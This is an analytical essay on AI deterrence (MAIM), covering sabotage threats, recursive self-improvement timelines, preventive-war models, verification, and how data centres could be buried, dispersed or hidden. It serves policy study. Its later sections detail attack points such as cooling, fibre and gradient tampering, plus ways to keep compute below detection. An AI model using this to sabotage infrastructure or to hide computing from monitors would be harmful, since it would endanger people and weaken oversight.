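David Abecassis's essay for MIRI tests MAIM against a checklist that he drew up from established work on deterrence, including Mazarr's. In his account, deterrence succeeds when:

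1. a state cannot take the unwanted action without crossing the red line;
2. other states can monitor the red line;
3. they can communicate it clearly;
4. they can credibly claim to be able to carry out their threat;
5. they can credibly claim to be willing to do so;
6. the threatened cost outweighs what the state stands to gain;
7. the state responds to costs and benefits.

The sixth condition is the most relevant to speed, though Abecassis finds the most serious faults in the red line. He expects sabotage to delay a project, not stop it. Developers track a model's performance closely during training, so they would have a good chance of noticing tampering and could return to an earlier saved version. He doubts that delay would deter a state that expects either to dominate its rival or be dominated by it. Rivals might then have to threaten assets beyond the AI project, which would turn MAIM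 into deterrence by punishment and make uncontrolled escalation more likely.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think sabotage or a missile strike could halt work in a given data centre almost at once. This is compatible with Abecassis's view, since a state might lose one data centre and continue elsewhere. But critics face a tension, because if sabotage only delays projects, it is a weak deterrent and also gives developers less reason to rush than an attack that would end their projects. Delay would mainly encourage close competitors to rush, because losing a few months could give the lead to a rival only months behind.

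Abecassis also suggests that MAIM might deter more than a simple calculation implies, because leaders often dislike risk. A high chance of losing an enormous investment or starting a conflict might stop them even if the expected gains favoured going ahead. But he also thinks fear or ambition might lead them to accept risks they would normally refuse. A government might also let private companies continue because it worried that any interference would spoil its chance of winning.

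### Threats that favour slower methods

The survival arithmetic gives some support to Hendrycks and Khoja's claim that threats tied to a recursion would steer developers towards slower methods. A 24-month project using a slower method, with a monthly sabotage risk of 2 per cent, has a 62 per cent chance of finishing. A three-month project using the recursion, with a monthly risk of 15 per cent, has about the same chance, so the developer could give up the recursion without increasing its overall risk of sabotage.

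A developer that chose the slower method would still give up 21 months. If its rival was close behind, it would accept this only if it expected the same threat to hold the rival back. The rival would also need to be able to tell the slower method from a recursion. Otherwise the monthly risk would stay near 15 per cent and the longer project would almost certainly fail. Threats can favour slower methods under these conditions, but a state does not create the conditions merely by announcing a threat.

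### The pressure to strike first

If developers rush to finish, their rivals may rush to sabotage them. In AI Frontiers, Arnold considers a government that has uncertain evidence that its rival is about to make a breakthrough. It can wait for better information, or it can attack and accept the risk of retaliation because domination would be worse. He fears that this choice could lead to a "preemptive spiral", in which each government expects to be attacked and defeated if it appears close to superintelligence, and so decides to attack first. Each also knows that the other is reasoning in the same way, which adds to the pressure. Rehman and colleagues had warned of "a hair-trigger balance of AI terror", because governments would struggle to know when the critical moment had come.

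The spiral only partly resembles the fear of a first strike in a nuclear crisis. A nuclear first strike can destroy the weapons the victim would have fired, but an attack on a data centre leaves in place most of the hackers, agents and missiles that threaten the attacker's own project. Attacking first therefore does little to protect that project, and it gives the victim a reason to retaliate. Arnold's reasoning becomes stronger if AI systems come to do much of the hacking, since disabling a rival's AI would then also reduce the rival's ability to attack.

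Even without that assumption, a government may attack early because it fears it will miss its last chance to stop a recursion if it waits. Developers who expected early attacks would no longer feel safe during the ordinary work that precedes a recursion, so they would have reason to hurry from the start.

### How long a recursion would last

Not everyone shares Hendrycks and Khoja's expectation that a recursion would last months to years. Arnold cites the philosopher Nick Bostrom's description of a "fast takeoff" lasting minutes, hours or days. Hendrycks and Khoja themselves quote OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, on the prospect of doing a decade of research in a year or a month.

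A recursion's chance of finishing depends greatly on how long it takes. If the risk of its being stopped is 15 per cent a month, a recursion that lasts a year has a 14 per cent chance of finishing, compared with 95 per cent for one that lasts ten days. Rivals also need time to notice the recursion and decide what to do. If this takes them two months, a three-month recursion is at risk for only one month, and its chance of finishing rises from 61 to 85 per cent.

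In an analysis for IAPS, Oscar Delaney writes that progress that is too fast may catch China unawares, while progress that is too slow may let China stay close enough to the United States that neither country gains a decisive advantage. Between these extremes, he thinks a recursion lasting months to years would probably give China time to notice and respond. He allows that a large breakthrough in algorithms could produce a sudden jump, but says this would be surprising given how steady progress has been.

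MAIM therefore works best if a recursion is slow enough for rivals to interrupt but fast enough to be worth interrupting. Months to years may well be the most likely duration, but the evidence is all projections, since no company has yet handed all of its AI research over to AI systems.

### A red line crossed in small steps

A developer might also avoid a response by approaching the red line so gradually that no single step seems to justify an attack. Strategists call this salami slicing. Abecassis expects it to be a problem for MAIM because AI will become steadily more useful to AI researchers, without sudden jumps. Delaney calls automated research a "fuzzy and continuous" red line and suggests the United States could gradually expand its computing capacity and training runs without ever giving China a clear reason to intervene.

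Figures from Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, show what such a rise might look like. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic reported that Claude "leads" 26 per cent of its AI research and development as of August, up from under 1 per cent in February. People still supervised this work, so it was well short of a recursion. Anthropic also used its own models to make the ratings, so a foreign government would have good reason to question the figure. But if the red line were fully autonomous research, a rival would have no grounds to act at 26 per cent and might have little time left if the share kept rising that fast.

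Outsiders can see only some of this progress. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026), AI systems reproduced about 20 per cent of the results in a test of existing research in 2024 and had mastered the test fifteen months later. The company adds that public tests cannot show how much AI is speeding up AI development, which requires evidence from inside AI companies. Such evidence can also mislead. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates advanced AI systems, reviewed the case in Anthropic's February 2026 risk report. It found that a survey about the use of Anthropic's models provided little evidence about the overall level of risk, partly because of its sample size and the way it framed its questions. METR also thought that Anthropic had overlooked the possibility of AI research accelerating substantially before full automation.

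This possibility is awkward for a red line drawn at full automation. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, explain why automation and acceleration can come apart. They define a self-sustaining acceleration as one in which AI systems are enough to speed up progress without any growth in human labour, computing power or other outside inputs. In their basic model, this happens when

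*s* + *a* × *c* > 1.

Here *s* is the percentage change in the pace of new algorithmic improvements when existing algorithms become 1 per cent more efficient, leaving aside any help from better AI. It is usually below 1 because ideas become harder to find. The other two terms describe the help from better AI. A 1 per cent gain in efficiency raises AI capabilities by *c* per cent, and a 1 per cent rise in capabilities speeds up the search for further improvements by *a* per cent.

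Fully automated research could still fail to accelerate out of rivals' reach if ideas became hard enough to find or if a shortage of computing power held back experiments. A rival that waited for full automation before attacking might therefore hit a project that was not pulling away. It might also miss an acceleration that began while humans were still doing part of the work.

Cunningham and his co-authors roughly estimated how close the industry is to self-sustaining acceleration. Using the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests, they calculated that acceleration would sustain itself if each one-point rise in the index made AI research at least 15 per cent more productive. Since the launch of AI coding agents, the gain per point has been around 9 per cent, though it appears to be growing. They stress that both the data and the model are very uncertain. Still, rival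 governments fear a lead that keeps growing by itself, and self-sustaining acceleration is closer to that than full automation is.

A foreign government would struggle to tell when a project had met the condition. Cunningham and colleagues list, among the biggest unknowns, how quickly algorithms are improving inside AI companies, how those companies divide their research spending, and what share of technical advances AI produces. They ask companies to publish these figures because researchers do not have them. A rival government would have to steal them or obtain them by agreement.

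Even good figures might come too late, because in the model from *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026), AI research can become self-amplifying before anyone sees it accelerate. It can also advance rapidly without being self-amplifying. Several organisations that share improvements can become self-amplifying together, even if none of them would alone, which would leave a saboteur with no single project to stop. These results are theoretical, but they identify ways a government could watch the right companies closely and still act at the wrong time.

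### Whether a gradual rise leaves a moment to act

A gradual rise offers no obvious moment for an attack, but rivals may not need one. Hendrycks and Khoja compare red lines to legal standards such as "reasonable", which influence behaviour even though nobody has defined them exactly. Delaney gives the example of NATO countries, which have not specified what a Russian aircraft would have to do before they shot it down. Russia is probably still more careful than it would be if it knew they would never shoot. Rivals could also begin with mild sabotage to show that a developer was approaching their limit, and become more forceful only if the developer continued.

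These examples leave out how ambiguity can encourage a developer to hurry. A Russian pilot who turns back is safe, and he gains nothing lasting by crossing NATO airspace quickly. A developer that doesn't know where the red line is faces some risk in every month of the project, as in the constant-risk example, and can reduce that risk by finishing sooner. If the line were clear, the developer would be in danger only after crossing it. Vague threats may therefore persuade cautious governments to hold back while giving determined ones more reason to rush. Drawing the line earlier in development, around something easier to count than automated research, would reduce this problem if states could agree on it.

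Mazarr expects superintelligence to emerge through many small, uneven advances, with some fields taking years to benefit, so that no country gains complete dominance all at once. If he is right, a threat of sabotage would not suddenly stop working, developers would gain much less by finishing first, and rivals would have less reason to attack. But he adds that perceptions will matter at least as much as reality, and that leaders who expected a sudden advantage might still be tempted to act on that belief. They could expect one even during a gradual rise, if they thought that the next few steps would let their rival pull away.

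## Formal models of hidden arming and preventive attack

A government whose AI project is under threat can give it up, carry on openly, or pay extra to hide or harden it. The same threat can lead one government to stop and another to hide its project, depending on how much success is worth to each and how much protection costs.

### A worked choice

Let restraint be worth zero. An open project is then worth

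(1 − *p*) × *V* − *C*,

where *V* is again the value of success, *C* the cost and *p* the chance that rivals stop the project. A hidden or hardened project is worth

(1 − *q*) × (1 − *r*) × *V* − *k* × *C*.

*q* is the chance that rivals stop the protected project, *r* is the chance that the delay from protecting it forfeits the prize, and *k* is the protected project's cost as a multiple of an open project's. Purely for illustration, suppose that *C* is 20, *p* is 0.8, *q* is 0.4 and *r* is 0.2. Engineers would need to estimate real values for *k* and *q*.

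| Value of success (*V*) | Cost multiplier (*k*) | Open project | Hidden project | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2 | 0 | 8 | The government hides its project |
| 100 | 3 | 0 | −12 | The government gains nothing by going ahead |
| 200 | 3 | 20 | 36 | The government hides its project |

If nobody threatened sabotage, an open project with a prize of 100 would be worth 80 and a hidden one would be worth 40 even at the lower cost multiplier, so the government would have no reason to hide. The threat therefore produces concealment in the top row and restraint in the middle row. The outcome changes from concealment to restraint when protection makes a project 2.4 times as expensive.

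When the prize is worth 200, no increase in the cost of hiding is enough by itself to make the government give up the project. Once *k* passes 3.8, the government does better to build in the open again, and the open project is still worth 20. The government would give up only if rivals raised their chance of stopping an open project to 90 per cent and hiding cost almost five times as much as building openly.

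The results also change if restraint means losing to a rival. Suppose the rival will win unless the government succeeds, and the government values this loss at −100. It suffers the loss whether it holds back or tries and fails, so success now leaves it 200 better off than restraint. Fear of losing has the same effect as doubling the prize, so a government that would have stopped in the middle row hides its project instead. If the threat also holds the rival back, this fear disappears.

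This calculation holds *p* and *q* fixed, but in practice rivals decide whether to attack after seeing what they can of a project. Political scientists have studied that decision for nuclear weapons for decades, and three of their models are relevant to MAIM.

### Attacking on suspicion

In *Known Unknowns*, Debs and Monteiro (2014) consider a state that can invest in new military power and an adversary that can start a preventive war to avoid being in a weaker position later. The investment takes time to produce that power. As the political scientist David Lake explained on the blog Duck of Minerva, this delay gives the adversary a chance to attack.

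If the adversary can perfectly observe a state's investment in new weapons, the two stay at peace. The state knows it would be attacked before the weapons were ready, so it doesn't build them, and the adversary has no reason to fight. MAIM's proponents hope for something close to this. But if the state might arm undetected, it may be tempted to acquire its new power before the adversary can respond. The adversary knows this and may attack without conclusive evidence that the state is arming.

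An attacker might need little evidence. Suppose that a government would lose 100 units if a rival succeeded, and 20 by launching an attack that was certain to prevent this. The government gains on average from attacking whenever it thinks there is more than a 20 per cent chance that the rival is building the dangerous system. If it attacks at 25 per cent and its estimates are sound, three out of four attacks will hit projects that were not dangerous. If attacks work only half the time, the threshold rises to 40 per cent. If the government can use a quiet cyber operation that always works and lose only 2 units by doing so, the threshold falls to 2 per cent.

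This is a problem for the lower steps of the escalation ladder. Covert sabotage does less harm than a missile, but because a government loses little by using it, it may do so on very weak evidence. Rivals could then sabotage even a developer that has respected the red line. Hiding would not fully protect a developer that has crossed it, since rivals might attack on suspicion alone.

The model's assumptions about who invests and why fit AI badly. Debs and Monteiro assume a state that arms to improve its position against an adversary, whereas private companies build most advanced AI, largely to sell it. Selling early AI systems also reduces the net cost of development. If sales covered the whole cost, *C* in the worked choice would be zero, and an open project would be worth pursuing unless sabotage were certain to stop it. Hiding would sacrifice some of those sales, so a commercial developer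 may be slower to hide than a government. Rivals can also infer little about a company's intentions from its spending, because it would buy many of the same chips whether or not it planned an intelligence recursion.

AI's military value is also far less certain than that of a known weapon. Models of preventive war often assume that states know how the balance of power will shift. *Peaceful Uncertainty* instead has states estimate future shifts from past and present capabilities. Fear of a rival's growing power then still causes wars, but fewer than the standard models predict. This is only partly reassuring for AI, because past capabilities may be a poor guide to what recursive self-improvement would produce.

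### Watching a programme over time

In *A Dynamic Theory of Nuclear Proliferation and Preventive War* (Bas and Coe, 2016), one state works on nuclear weapons over many rounds while another monitors it with imperfect information about its progress. Unless the two make a deal, the observer waits until a weapon seems imminent before attacking. The outcome then depends largely on luck, because neither side controls when the programme will advance or when the observer will find out. The first state may get the weapon before the observer expects it, or the observer may attack a programme less advanced than it feared.

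Bas and Coe's mathematical appendix divides the programme into an early stage and a late stage, and only the late stage can produce a weapon. The observer attacks at once if it learns that the programme has reached the late stage, so the boundary between the stages works like a red line.

Much depends on what the observer concludes when it learns nothing. Suppose that an early programme has a 20 per cent chance of reaching the late stage in each round, and that a late one has a 10 per cent chance of producing a weapon. If the observer starts out certain that the programme is at the early stage and then receives no news of its stage, Bas and Coe's formula gives these estimates:

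| Rounds without news | Estimated chance that the programme is at the late stage |
|---|---|
| 1 | 18% |
| 3 | 43% |
| 5 | 59% |

As the observer's estimated probability that the programme has passed the early stage rises, the observer gains less by waiting and may eventually attack without having detected anything. Clear evidence that the programme is still at that stage resets the probability to zero. A developer that blocks all foreign intelligence therefore blocks reassuring reports as well as alarming ones, which makes an attack more likely if the developer is harmless.

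Suspicion can level off. If a programme in the late stage had a 40 per cent chance of producing a weapon in each round, an observer would never put the chance that the programme had reached that stage above 37.5 per cent, because it would probably have succeeded by now and the observer would have noticed. Bas and Coe assume that everyone learns immediately when a state acquires the weapon, which is doubtful for AI because a developer could keep a finished system secret. If it did, the estimated chance that the project had left the early stage after five rounds with no sign of success would be 67 per cent instead of 31 per cent. A short recursion would then be alarming even without visible results.

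Perhaps the most awkward result for MAIM is that, without a deal, the state keeps investing even though it knows that the observer will attack if it detects the late stage. This is partly because Bas and Coe assume that investment costs nothing and that the observer never offers the state more than is needed to keep the peace, so the state has little to lose from an attack. AI developers have expensive data centres to lose, so deterrence is more likely to work on them. But the result lends support to Rehman and colleagues' objection that obeying a threat saves a government little.

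*Nuclear Dynamics and Conflicting Effects of Foreign Policy Initiatives*, a Chicago Policy Review article summarising Bas and Coe's work, lists sabotage and better intelligence among the policies that may discourage some states from seeking nuclear weapons while encouraging others. One plausible reason is that an observer who can slow a programme can tolerate it for longer, so a state that expects this tolerance runs less risk by starting one.

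In the model, one state builds and the other watches, whereas the United States and China would each do both. The model also fixes the chance that intelligence will reveal a programme's stage, so the builder can't choose to hide. It can therefore show how secrecy affects an observer, but not whether a threat causes secrecy.

### The trade-off between transparency and security

Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, model a state that can arm and choose how much to reveal. Its rival can respond with an attack, sanctions or an arms build-up of its own. If the arming state stays closed, the rival has to rely on spies and satellites. Greater openness makes inspectors more likely to catch cheating, but it may also let them learn where the state's forces are weak, recruit informants or choose targets for a later strike.

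In an arms control deal, the rival rewards the state for holding back and withdraws the reward if it catches the state arming. Leaving aside the small discount for future payoffs, the state has no reason to arm secretly when

[*u* + *d* × (1 − *u*)] × *R* ≥ *u* × *G* − *I*.

In this inequality, *u* is the chance that a secret effort produces the new weapons in a given period, *d* is the chance that monitoring detects an effort that has not yet succeeded, and *R* is the largest reward the rival can give. *G* is what the state would gain from the weapons compared with being caught and punished, and *I* is the cost of the effort. The left-hand side is the reward the state can expect to lose by cheating, and the right-hand side is what it can expect to gain.

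Suppose that *R* is 50, *G* is 200 and *I* is 2. Monitoring then needs to catch cheating only 29 per cent of the time if cheating has a 10 per cent chance of success in each period, but 70 per cent of the time if that chance is 20 per cent. A project that could finish quickly therefore needs much closer inspection than a slow one, which would make any agreement about a fast recursion harder to sustain.

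In Coe and Vaynman's model, even a very strong temptation to cheat need not prevent a deal. If inspections revealed nothing of military value, a state could admit more inspectors until its rival was sure to catch any cheating, and both sides would save the cost of an arms race. A deal is harder to reach when inspections also make the state easier to attack. They must then reveal enough to prove that the state is complying, but not so much that the rival would rather exploit what it has learned than keep the deal. Sometimes no level of inspection meets both requirements.

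The severity of this trade-off depends on what inspectors have to see and what other secrets are nearby. Coe and Vaynman compare a ban on producing the material for nuclear bombs with a ban on building bombs from it. Production takes place in a few large facilities, but building the bombs is quicker, smaller in scale and easier to disguise as ordinary explosives testing, so inspectors would need access to many military bases.

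Iraq shows what can happen when a state cannot safely prove that it isn't arming. It had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996, though it planned to resume them after sanctions ended. Coe and Vaynman argue that it still obstructed the most intrusive inspections because it feared that the United States would use them to help overthrow Saddam Hussein. American intelligence agencies knew that Iraq had previously hidden weapons programmes, so the lack of direct evidence did not reassure them. In 2002 they concluded, almost entirely on presumption, that Iraq was still pursuing such weapons, and the United States invaded the following year.

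Coe and Vaynman find the same trade-off between the world wars. Britain resisted inspections that might have revealed its military weaknesses, while France wanted inspections to be sure that Germany remained weaker. The powers were more successful at limiting large warships because they could check compliance through espionage. During the Cold War, the superpowers mostly limited weapons that each could monitor from outside, and they accepted inspections in the rare cases where these seemed fairly safe. The arms races in these cases account for almost 40 per cent of the world's arming over two centuries, though the trade-off did not necessarily cause all of it.

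The model suggests that threats of sabotage would affect inspections of AI projects in two opposing ways. Threats would make life without a deal worse, so a state would gain more by complying. Suppose they make having no deal worse for the state by 30. In the example with a 20 per cent chance of successful cheating, *R* rises to 80 and *G*, which is measured against the punishment for cheating, rises to 230. Monitoring now has to catch cheating only 44 per cent of the time, down from 70. This supports Hendrycks and Khoja's hope that deterrence will lead to verification.

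However, information from inspections, such as a map of a data centre's power supply, is more dangerous in the hands of a rival that has prepared for sabotage. Threats thus reduce the amount of inspection needed for a deal but may also reduce the amount that a developer can safely allow, and the model does not establish which effect is larger. This makes more sense of Hendrycks and colleagues' request that states leave their projects unfortified, because a developer whose rivals can already stop its project risks less by admitting inspectors. Inspection would be hardest to accept for a developer that had already hidden or hardened its work.

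### Whether AI can escape the trade-off

Vaynman returned to the problem with Tristan Volpe in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025). RAND and Perry World House, a University of Pennsylvania research centre, published this collection of papers in September 2025.

Vaynman and Volpe place AI in a "dead zone" for arms control because its civilian and military uses look alike and are spread across much of the economy and the armed forces. Inspectors at a nuclear power plant learn little about a country's conventional forces, but to verify limits on an AI model, they would probably need to see its algorithms and training data and learn how its owners use it, which could expose both military systems and trade secrets.

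Miles Brundage is more hopeful in the same collection, arguing that verification is feasible for the most advanced systems because a chip can perform only a limited number of calculations a second and a few suppliers dominate the industry. Inspectors could therefore try to account for how a country uses most of its computing power. The two papers may disagree less than they seem to, since counting calculations could reveal less than examining a model. But computing power is an unreliable guide to progress, as Arnold argued, and inspectors might still need to know whether people or AI systems were directing the research.

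Vaynman and Volpe suggest that leading states and companies form a cartel to keep military AI distinguishable from civilian AI. Its members could require digital watermarks, special hardware or separate networks for military systems, and deny technology to outsiders who refused to comply. This might make weapons easier to count, but it would do little to help MAIM work, because an intelligence recursion could happen entirely within a civilian company and still alarm a foreign government.

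The two authors also assume that no major power will be far ahead for long, and that commercial developers will be fairly open about their breakthroughs. Those assumptions may well hold while companies compete for customers. However, they exclude much of the danger that MAIM is supposed to address, and a strong enough threat of sabotage could lead developers to hide their breakthroughs.

### How large the prize is, and who believes it

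All these calculations depend on how much a lead in AI is worth. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, James Fearon doubts that AI could give a state a decisive advantage. He argues that to disarm an enemy, a state would have to find and destroy submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and hidden weapons at almost the same time. Thousands of steps would have to go right in an operation that nobody could test beforehand, while the enemy could add decoys or move its forces at random. Even a perfect missile shield would not be enough, because a desperate enemy could smuggle bombs into the attacker's cities.

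Fearon doubts that a lead in AGI would transform the balance between nuclear powers. He points out that North Korea has 7 per cent of the population of the United States and a tiny economy, yet its nuclear weapons make it quite secure against invasion, even by a country with a much stronger economy and military.

If he is right, the lower stakes give both sides less reason to behave as MAIM's critics fear. With a prize of 40 in the worked choice, an open project would be worth −12 under threat and a hidden one −21 at the lower cost multiplier, so the developer would stop. Its rival would also have less reason to make the threat. If the rival would lose only 15 from a foreign success and 20 from attacking, attacking would never be worthwhile.

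Fearon's argument mainly concerns one state using AGI against another. He says he has no considered view on AI systems that threaten security through their own agency, so his argument doesn't address the other motive for sabotage, the fear that a developer will lose control of its AI. He also expects that even failed attempts to escape nuclear vulnerability will provoke costly and dangerous countermeasures.

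Karl Mueller, who also contributed to the collection, shares Mazarr's view that leaders' beliefs matter at least as much as what AGI can do. A leader who expects a decisive shift in power will act as though the prize were 200, even if a better-informed analyst would say 40. Mueller also warns against assuming that China would want to stop an American project. It might prefer to let American companies make the breakthroughs, steal or copy their work, and then put the technology to better use. Sabotage would then damage a source of technology useful to China, and developers would have more to fear from spies than saboteurs.

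Mueller sees a conflict between protecting a project and reassuring a rival, since a state "cannot maximize both protection to deter and vulnerability to reassure." The United States would also find it hard to make its AI industry vulnerable on purpose, because the industry is large, has many duplicate facilities and belongs mostly to private companies. The duplicate facilities give it some protection even if nobody is trying to defeat MAIM, although a cheap attack with a small chance of success may still tempt a rival.

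Mueller advises the leading country not to exaggerate AGI's military potential when its rival is already insecure. He admits that the American government has limited influence over this, because AI companies have strong reasons to make large claims to attract investment. Those claims could raise a foreign government's estimate of what AGI is worth, whether or not the companies can deliver.

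## Engineering evidence on burying, dispersing and hiding compute

The worked choice used made-up values for how much protection adds to a project's cost and how much it lowers the chance that rivals stop the project. Engineering evidence can replace some of these guesses.

In September 2026 Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, ranked xAI's Colossus 2 as the largest AI data centre in operation, at about 946 megawatts (MW). A large nuclear reactor produces roughly that much electricity. Almost all the power that chips use turns into heat, so at full capacity the site has to get rid of more than 900 MW of heat.

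### Burying a data centre

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang estimate that an underground data centre would take three to five times as long to build as one on the surface and would cost several hundred billion dollars in total. They also argue that it would be hard to cool and expand, and that burying it would not protect it from insiders.

*Data centers are caught in the crossfire of the Iran war* (Jones, 2026) reports a much lower outside estimate, though it comes from Larry Hall, who owns a Kansas firm that sells bunkers. Hall puts the cost of a new underground data centre, hardened against nuclear attack, at more than $2,000 a square foot in the United States, about twice the cost of building above ground. He expects construction to take more than three years, compared with one and a half to three years on the surface. His figures exclude servers, power and cooling. Power and cooling would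 be among the hardest problems at a site like Colossus 2.

Part of the gap between the estimates may come from the size of the project. According to Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?*, data centres with a total capacity of 10,000 MW would cost about $90 billion to build and another $150 billion to equip with servers, or $240 billion before any burial. At the same prices, a site as large as Colossus 2 would cost about $23 billion. If burial doubled the cost of construction but not the cost of servers, the total would rise to about $31 billion, or 1.4 times as much. In the worked choice, a government with a prize of 100 stopped hiding its project only when protection made it 2.4 times as expensive. Burial would have to raise construction costs almost fivefold to reach that level.

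Delay may therefore discourage burial more than expense does. If a surface site takes 1.5 to 3 years to build, a buried one would take 4.5 to 15 years by the multiple that MAIM's proponents give, and a rival might have won by then. Hall's figures imply a much shorter delay. A government could also start digging before it needed the site, an option Delaney raises in his IAPS analysis.

Cooling limits how much protection burial can give. A buried site would still need cooling equipment or outlets at the surface to remove heat, and probably power lines too. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* points out that an attacker can take a large computing cluster offline by disabling its cooling systems, transformers or generators. The chips underground might survive such an attack, and the owner could restart them after replacing the damaged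 equipment. In that case, burial would mean that the strike delayed the project instead of destroying it.

A buried site could also become too small. Epoch AI's *Power demands of frontier AI training* forecasts that the largest individual training runs in 2030 will draw between 4,000 and 16,000 MW. An underground site with the capacity of Colossus 2 would supply between 6 and 24 per cent of that power, and its owner would have to excavate more rock to expand the site.

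Few companies have built underground. Miller (2026), in *Inside the World of Underground Data Bunkers*, calls such facilities a specialised niche and an expensive solution. Murat Kantarcioglu, a computer scientist at Virginia Tech, told Jones that the cheapest way to protect data is to keep copies in different regions. Copies would save a trained model from destruction, but the developer would still need enough working chips to continue training it.

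### Training one model at many sites

Companies have a commercial reason to spread training over several sites, because electricity suppliers struggle to provide thousands of megawatts in one place. According to Epoch AI, US requests to connect a site of 200 MW or more to the grid take over 55 months to process. Smaller sites can use spare capacity at existing power plants.

The simplest way to share the work is data parallelism. Every site holds a full copy of the model. At each step, each site takes a share of a batch of training data and calculates how to adjust the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour, so that the model performs better on that share. The sites then exchange these proposed adjustments, known as gradients, combine them and apply the same update to every copy before starting the next step.

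Exchanging gradients between sites can slow training because signals take time to travel and the links have limited bandwidth. Developers could exchange gradients less often by using larger batches, but beyond a certain batch size, extra data improves each step very little.

Epoch AI tested these limits with a hypothetical training run drawing 10,000 MW. In its plan, 4,800 km of optical fibre would link 23 sites in the eastern half of the United States, which would train a model with 72 trillion parameters in about 100 days. Each batch would take about five seconds to process. Epoch AI allowed a quarter of a second for each exchange of data between sites, so the run would take about five days longer even if the chips sat idle during every exchange.

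Distance was a minor problem, since a signal would cross the whole network in about 24 milliseconds. Data volume was a bigger problem, because each link would have to carry 6 petabits a second, 30 times the capacity of the MAREA cable under the Atlantic. Yet Epoch AI estimated that the network would cost $410 million, less than 1 per cent of the cost of building the data centres.

The training runs companies had carried out by 2025 were less ambitious. Google split the training of Gemini 2.5 across several nearby data centre buildings. Nvidia tested training a 340-billion-parameter model across two data centres 1,000 km apart. Microsoft plans a network of large AI data centres for distributed training, including a site in Wisconsin designed to use several thousand megawatts. These cases show that the method works, but none involves dozens of distant sites or an enemy trying to disrupt them.

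Epoch AI expects companies to prefer single large campuses as long as they can get enough power, because linked sites are harder to manage and each connection can fail. Companies with linked sites would also need permits in many places. A company that spreads out its compute to protect against sabotage would accept these difficulties earlier than one that only wants electricity.

Dispersal would make a training run harder to destroy. In Epoch AI's plan, the average site provides a little over 4 per cent of the computing power. If an attack destroyed one such site and the others carried on, a 100-day run would take about 105 days. An attacker would have to destroy 12 of the 23 sites to more than double the run's length. Because each site has a full copy of the model, the developer would also keep most of its progress.

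Other attacks would do more damage. Saboteurs could cut the fibre, which nobody can guard along all 4,800 km, and interrupt training until engineers found another route. A saboteur inside one site could tamper with the gradients it sends out, and the errors would spread to every copy of the model unless the developer caught them. Delaney notes that the electromagnetic pulse from a high-altitude nuclear explosion could damage electronics and power grids across the continental United States. Dispersal within one country offers little protection against such an attack, although few governments would launch one.

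### Why linked sites remain visible

The sites in Epoch AI's plan range from about 300 to 800 MW, so dispersing the run would not hide it. A developer might use much smaller sites, but the links between them would make this difficult, because with data parallelism each site has to send and receive gradients for the whole model, however few chips it has.

Epoch AI's figures imply a minimum site size of roughly 82 MW. Each site needs two links of 6 petabits a second, one to each neighbour. A server rack in the plan can send 28.8 terabits a second, so the two links would take the full capacity of about 417 racks, each using about 0.2 MW. A smaller site would need different equipment, slower exchanges or compressed gradients. Smaller models would also lower the minimum, since they have fewer parameters to exchange.

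Ordinary internet connections are far too slow for this method. Epoch AI calculates that a 10-gigabit-per-second business connection would need about a second to send the gradients for a model of only 560 million parameters. At 60 megabits per second, a typical home upload speed, sending them would take about two and a half minutes.

Researchers are finding ways to train with less communication. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale* reports that training over the internet is growing about 20-fold a year and is technically feasible at the scale of the most advanced models. But it considers decentralised developers unlikely to gather that much computing power this decade. A government might do so sooner because it could direct chips to a project instead of relying on volunteers or small firms.

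### Why research by AI agents disperses more easily

Copies of a finished model, usually called agents, would do much of the work in an intelligence recursion by writing code, reading results and proposing experiments. Agents can work for hours without exchanging gradients and need to share only files and messages. The sites in Epoch AI's example, by contrast, would exchange about 144 terabytes of gradients every five seconds, assuming two bytes per number.

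Part of modern training can also be spread across sites. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many tasks, and the developer adjusts it to make successful behaviour more likely. Separate sites can generate these attempts, send back the text and scores, and receive an updated model from time to time. Epoch AI says this work, like producing artificial training data, is easier to divide than ordinary training, and expects it to use much of the computing power in a very large project. Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet* concludes that governments should still be able to keep track of who trains the most advanced models, but that a shift to reinforcement learning could make this harder.

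Small sites could be enough for such work. If one of the racks in Epoch AI's plan could run a copy of the model, a building with a 1 MW supply could hold about five of those racks. A hundred such buildings would provide 100 MW of computing power for agents, and none would need a 6-petabit-per-second link.

Agents still have to test their ideas, however, and some tests involve training large models on chips that work closely together. A shortage of computing power for experiments could therefore slow a dispersed recursion even if the agents had plenty to run on. A developer might keep the experiments at one large site and move the agents elsewhere. Rivals could then slow the research by attacking that site, but would find it harder to stop the agents.

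### What gives a site away

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) examines how detection becomes harder as data centres get smaller. It measures size as the equivalent number of Nvidia H100s, a widely used AI chip, and assumes that each chip and its supporting equipment draw about one kilowatt. Cooling equipment is the main sign that a building is a data centre.

| Size in H100-equivalents | Power | Typical cooling | Appearance from above |
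|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | About 10 MW | Cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers | Unusual for such a small building |
| 1,000 | About 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers | Similar to a hospital, hotel or supermarket |
| 100 | About 0.1 MW | Ordinary air-conditioning units | Fits in a 12-metre container with no distinctive features |

A 10 MW data centre might cover only 2,000 square metres. In the United States, just 3 per cent of commercial buildings of 18,500 square metres or less have a cooling tower, compared with 43 per cent of larger ones. A row of cooling towers beside a building that small is therefore suspicious. Colossus 2, which has more than 90 times the power of a 10 MW site, could not realistically pass for something else.

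The evidence for the 10 MW limit is thin. It comes from a test by the researcher Joshua Clymer, whose image classifier found every data centre above that size in its sample and missed all four below it. Koopmanschap and Barten caution that a single public study can't establish the smallest site anyone could detect, and intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller ones.

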